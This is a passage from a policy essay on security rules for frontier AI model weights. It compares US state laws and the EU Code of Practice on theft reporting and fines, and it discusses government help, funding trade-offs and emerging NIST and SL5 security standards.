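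| New York, RAISE Act | Much the same as California, after amendments in 2026 | Much the same as California | January 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

None of these laws specifies a RAND level. Article 55 does not define what counts as adequate, and the EU's Code of Practice, published in July 2025, fills in the detail. The Code is voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they comply with the Act.

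A company that signs the Code has to state which attackers its security is meant to stop, and these have to include outsiders not backed by a state, as well as insiders. It also agrees to specific measures:

- It keeps a register of every device and location that holds the weights, and encrypts them in storage and in transit.
- It limits who and what can reach the weights, and checks the background of people with access.
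- It tests its defences, with outside reviewers if its own staff lack the expertise.

A company can use other measures if they achieve the same goals. The security commitment does not apply to a model less capable than one anyone can download, which fits the argument that a thief gains little by stealing such a model.

The Code does not require protection against the most capable states. It does require protection against insiders, but does not specify how skilled or well-placed an insider a company has to stop. It is therefore unclear whether a company meets this requirement if it excludes "sophisticated insiders" from the threats it protects against, as Anthropic does.

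The EU and California also differ on what a company must report after a theft. Signatories of the Code must tell the EU's AI Office within five days if someone copies a model's weights without permission. California requires a report within 15 days, but only if the theft leads to death or injury. A company would therefore not have to tell California that a government had copied its model and used it for espionage. Neither rule requires the company to tell the public, so thefts could still be missing from the public record.

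The American fines are too small to affect how much a large company spends on security. Anthropic's revenue was about $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or $1 million roughly every eight minutes. Adding $1 million to the $5 billion that a theft costs the developer in the earlier invented example barely changes the best amount to spend on security. The EU's maximum fine, 3% of a year's turnover, is much more serious. For Anthropic, it would be about $2 billion at the third-quarter rate of revenue.

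California also gives companies a reason to promise less, because it fines them for breaking their own frameworks. A vague framework therefore carries less legal risk than a demanding one. Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation is still legally unclear.

In *Regulating AI Agents*, Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) find that the EU's Code includes extensive cybersecurity measures, but that the Act leaves a lot to industry, divides enforcement between national authorities and the AI Office, and relies on technical experts whom governments struggle to hire. Their subject is AI agents, but a regulator without such experts would also struggle to inspect a developer's defences.

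Some people object that security laws burden new companies and protect established ones. The American laws largely avoid this problem, because a start-up with less than $500 million in revenue does not need to publish a framework. The EU has no revenue threshold, so a small company that trains a large enough model has the same basic duty as Google. A future law that required SL5 would make the objection much stronger, since only a few companies could afford the necessary buildings. Lawmakers could reply that a company too small to protect a very dangerous model should not hold one, or they could let such companies rent space at a secure site.

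The American duties fall on companies that train models, so a young cloud company that stores a frontier model's weights has no duty of its own under them. Article 55 covers the model's physical infrastructure, so developers have a legal reason to demand good security from their hosts, but they have to enforce those demands through contracts.

### What government could supply

Companies cannot buy some kinds of protection at any price. For example, a developer cannot collect foreign intelligence or check a job applicant against classified files. Thiergart and colleagues describe their vetting scheme as the closest a private company could get to a government clearance, and they are unsure whether it would be enough.

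Nevo's essay proposes that the US government take this on over two to three years. Intelligence agencies would warn companies about planned thefts and speed up security clearances for key staff. Every quarter, teams from the NSA, the CIA and the military's Cyber Command would test important AI systems by attacking them with zero-days, physical break-ins and real insiders' logins. The energy or defence department would first build small secure sites for inference. Full-scale sites would follow, which the government would own and run in partnership with companies, like the national laboratories the energy department funds.

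*Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026), a paper from the Washington think tank American Security Project, points out that the federal government does not currently designate data centres as a critical infrastructure sector. No agency is therefore responsible for analysing threats to them or leading the response to an attack.

Ordinary government methods may also work poorly for AI companies. Thiergart argues that US clearances take too long, that many of the industry's technical staff are not US citizens and cannot be replaced, and that the secrecy rules of intelligence programmes would slow research too much. She suggests instead rewarding companies that reach a certain level of security, for example with cheaper electricity or exemptions from building rules.

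The earlier invented example shows how a government might share the cost. Raising the company's yearly security spending from $80 million to $180 million would be best for everyone taken together, but it would save the company only $50 million. A grant of slightly more than $50 million, paid only if the company spent the full $180 million, would be enough to persuade it. If the government instead refunded a fixed share of all the company's security spending, it would have to pay 75%, or $135 million, to get the same result. The conditional grant is much cheaper, but it requires the government to be able to check what the company has done.

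Taxpayers might reasonably ask why they should pay anything to help companies with as much cash as Anthropic. Public money is easiest to justify for things that a single company cannot supply or that benefit everyone, such as intelligence, test attacks and research on secure chips. It is much harder to justify subsidising an ordinary company's locks and guards.

Others worry that help from the government would give it some control over companies. An agency that vets researchers can influence whom a company hires, and one that owns a data centre can decide which models run there. Ladish thinks government help is probably necessary but accepts that it carries risks. Nevo replies that the government should first develop the tools and leave open whether companies must use them. This answers the worry fairly well for intelligence and test attacks, which a company can accept without giving up any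 decisions. It is less convincing for government-owned data centres, because a company that moved its best models into one could not easily leave.

State help would not guarantee success either. Lahav and Nevo point out that the NSA's own hacking tools have leaked several times.

### What customers, insurers and investors could demand

Large customers could make security a condition of buying without any new law. But a bank that uses Claude cares mainly about its own documents. It loses little if someone copies the model's weights, so it has no strong reason to pay more for a supplier that protects them.

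Even a customer or insurer that did care would find it hard to judge a developer's defences, as the dispute over the December 2026 ratings showed. A common standard would help, because auditors could check each company against the same requirements. Several are being developed. At a workshop in July 2026, NIST (2026), the US agency for technical standards, heard presentations on a RAND standard for SL3, the SL5 draft, and a framework from CAISI, the government's centre for testing AI. In the same month, Guo and Tomlinson (2026) published *AI Data Center Security Analysis*, a first NIST draft on securing AI data centres.

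Existing standards for data centres do not fit AI well. According to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI*, ordinary monitoring tools may not keep up with the volume of data in an AI cluster, and operators may hesitate to isolate a suspicious machine because leaving its chips idle is expensive. The foundation recommends adding AI-specific requirements to an established NIST standard, as the SL5 draft does.

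A standard is supposed to save investors from having to take a company's word for its security, so it also needs an independent judge. The SL5 draft instead has the company's own chief security officer or site security manager certify that a building meets the requirements, which is practical while no outside body has the expertise.

The voluntary accord that President Trump and six companies signed at the White House on 29 September 2026 might help with this. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Nobody can enforce the accord in court, but the audit could still give investors and insurers better evidence than a company's own statements do, if it covers the security of model weights and the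 company publishes the results. In October, Trump put Jay Clayton, his director of national intelligence, in charge of a new "Super Intelligence Force", according to Gizmodo.

The federal government may have more influence as a customer than through the accord. NIST took comments on its draft until 25 September 2026, and the final version may shape both federal purchasing rules and commercial practice, according to *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security*, an analysis published by the law firm Wiley. Agencies that handle secrets have more reason than most buyers to care who else has a copy of the model they use, and they can inspect a supplier before signing a contract. If they required the standard, a developer that wanted their business would have to meet it, at least at the sites that served them.
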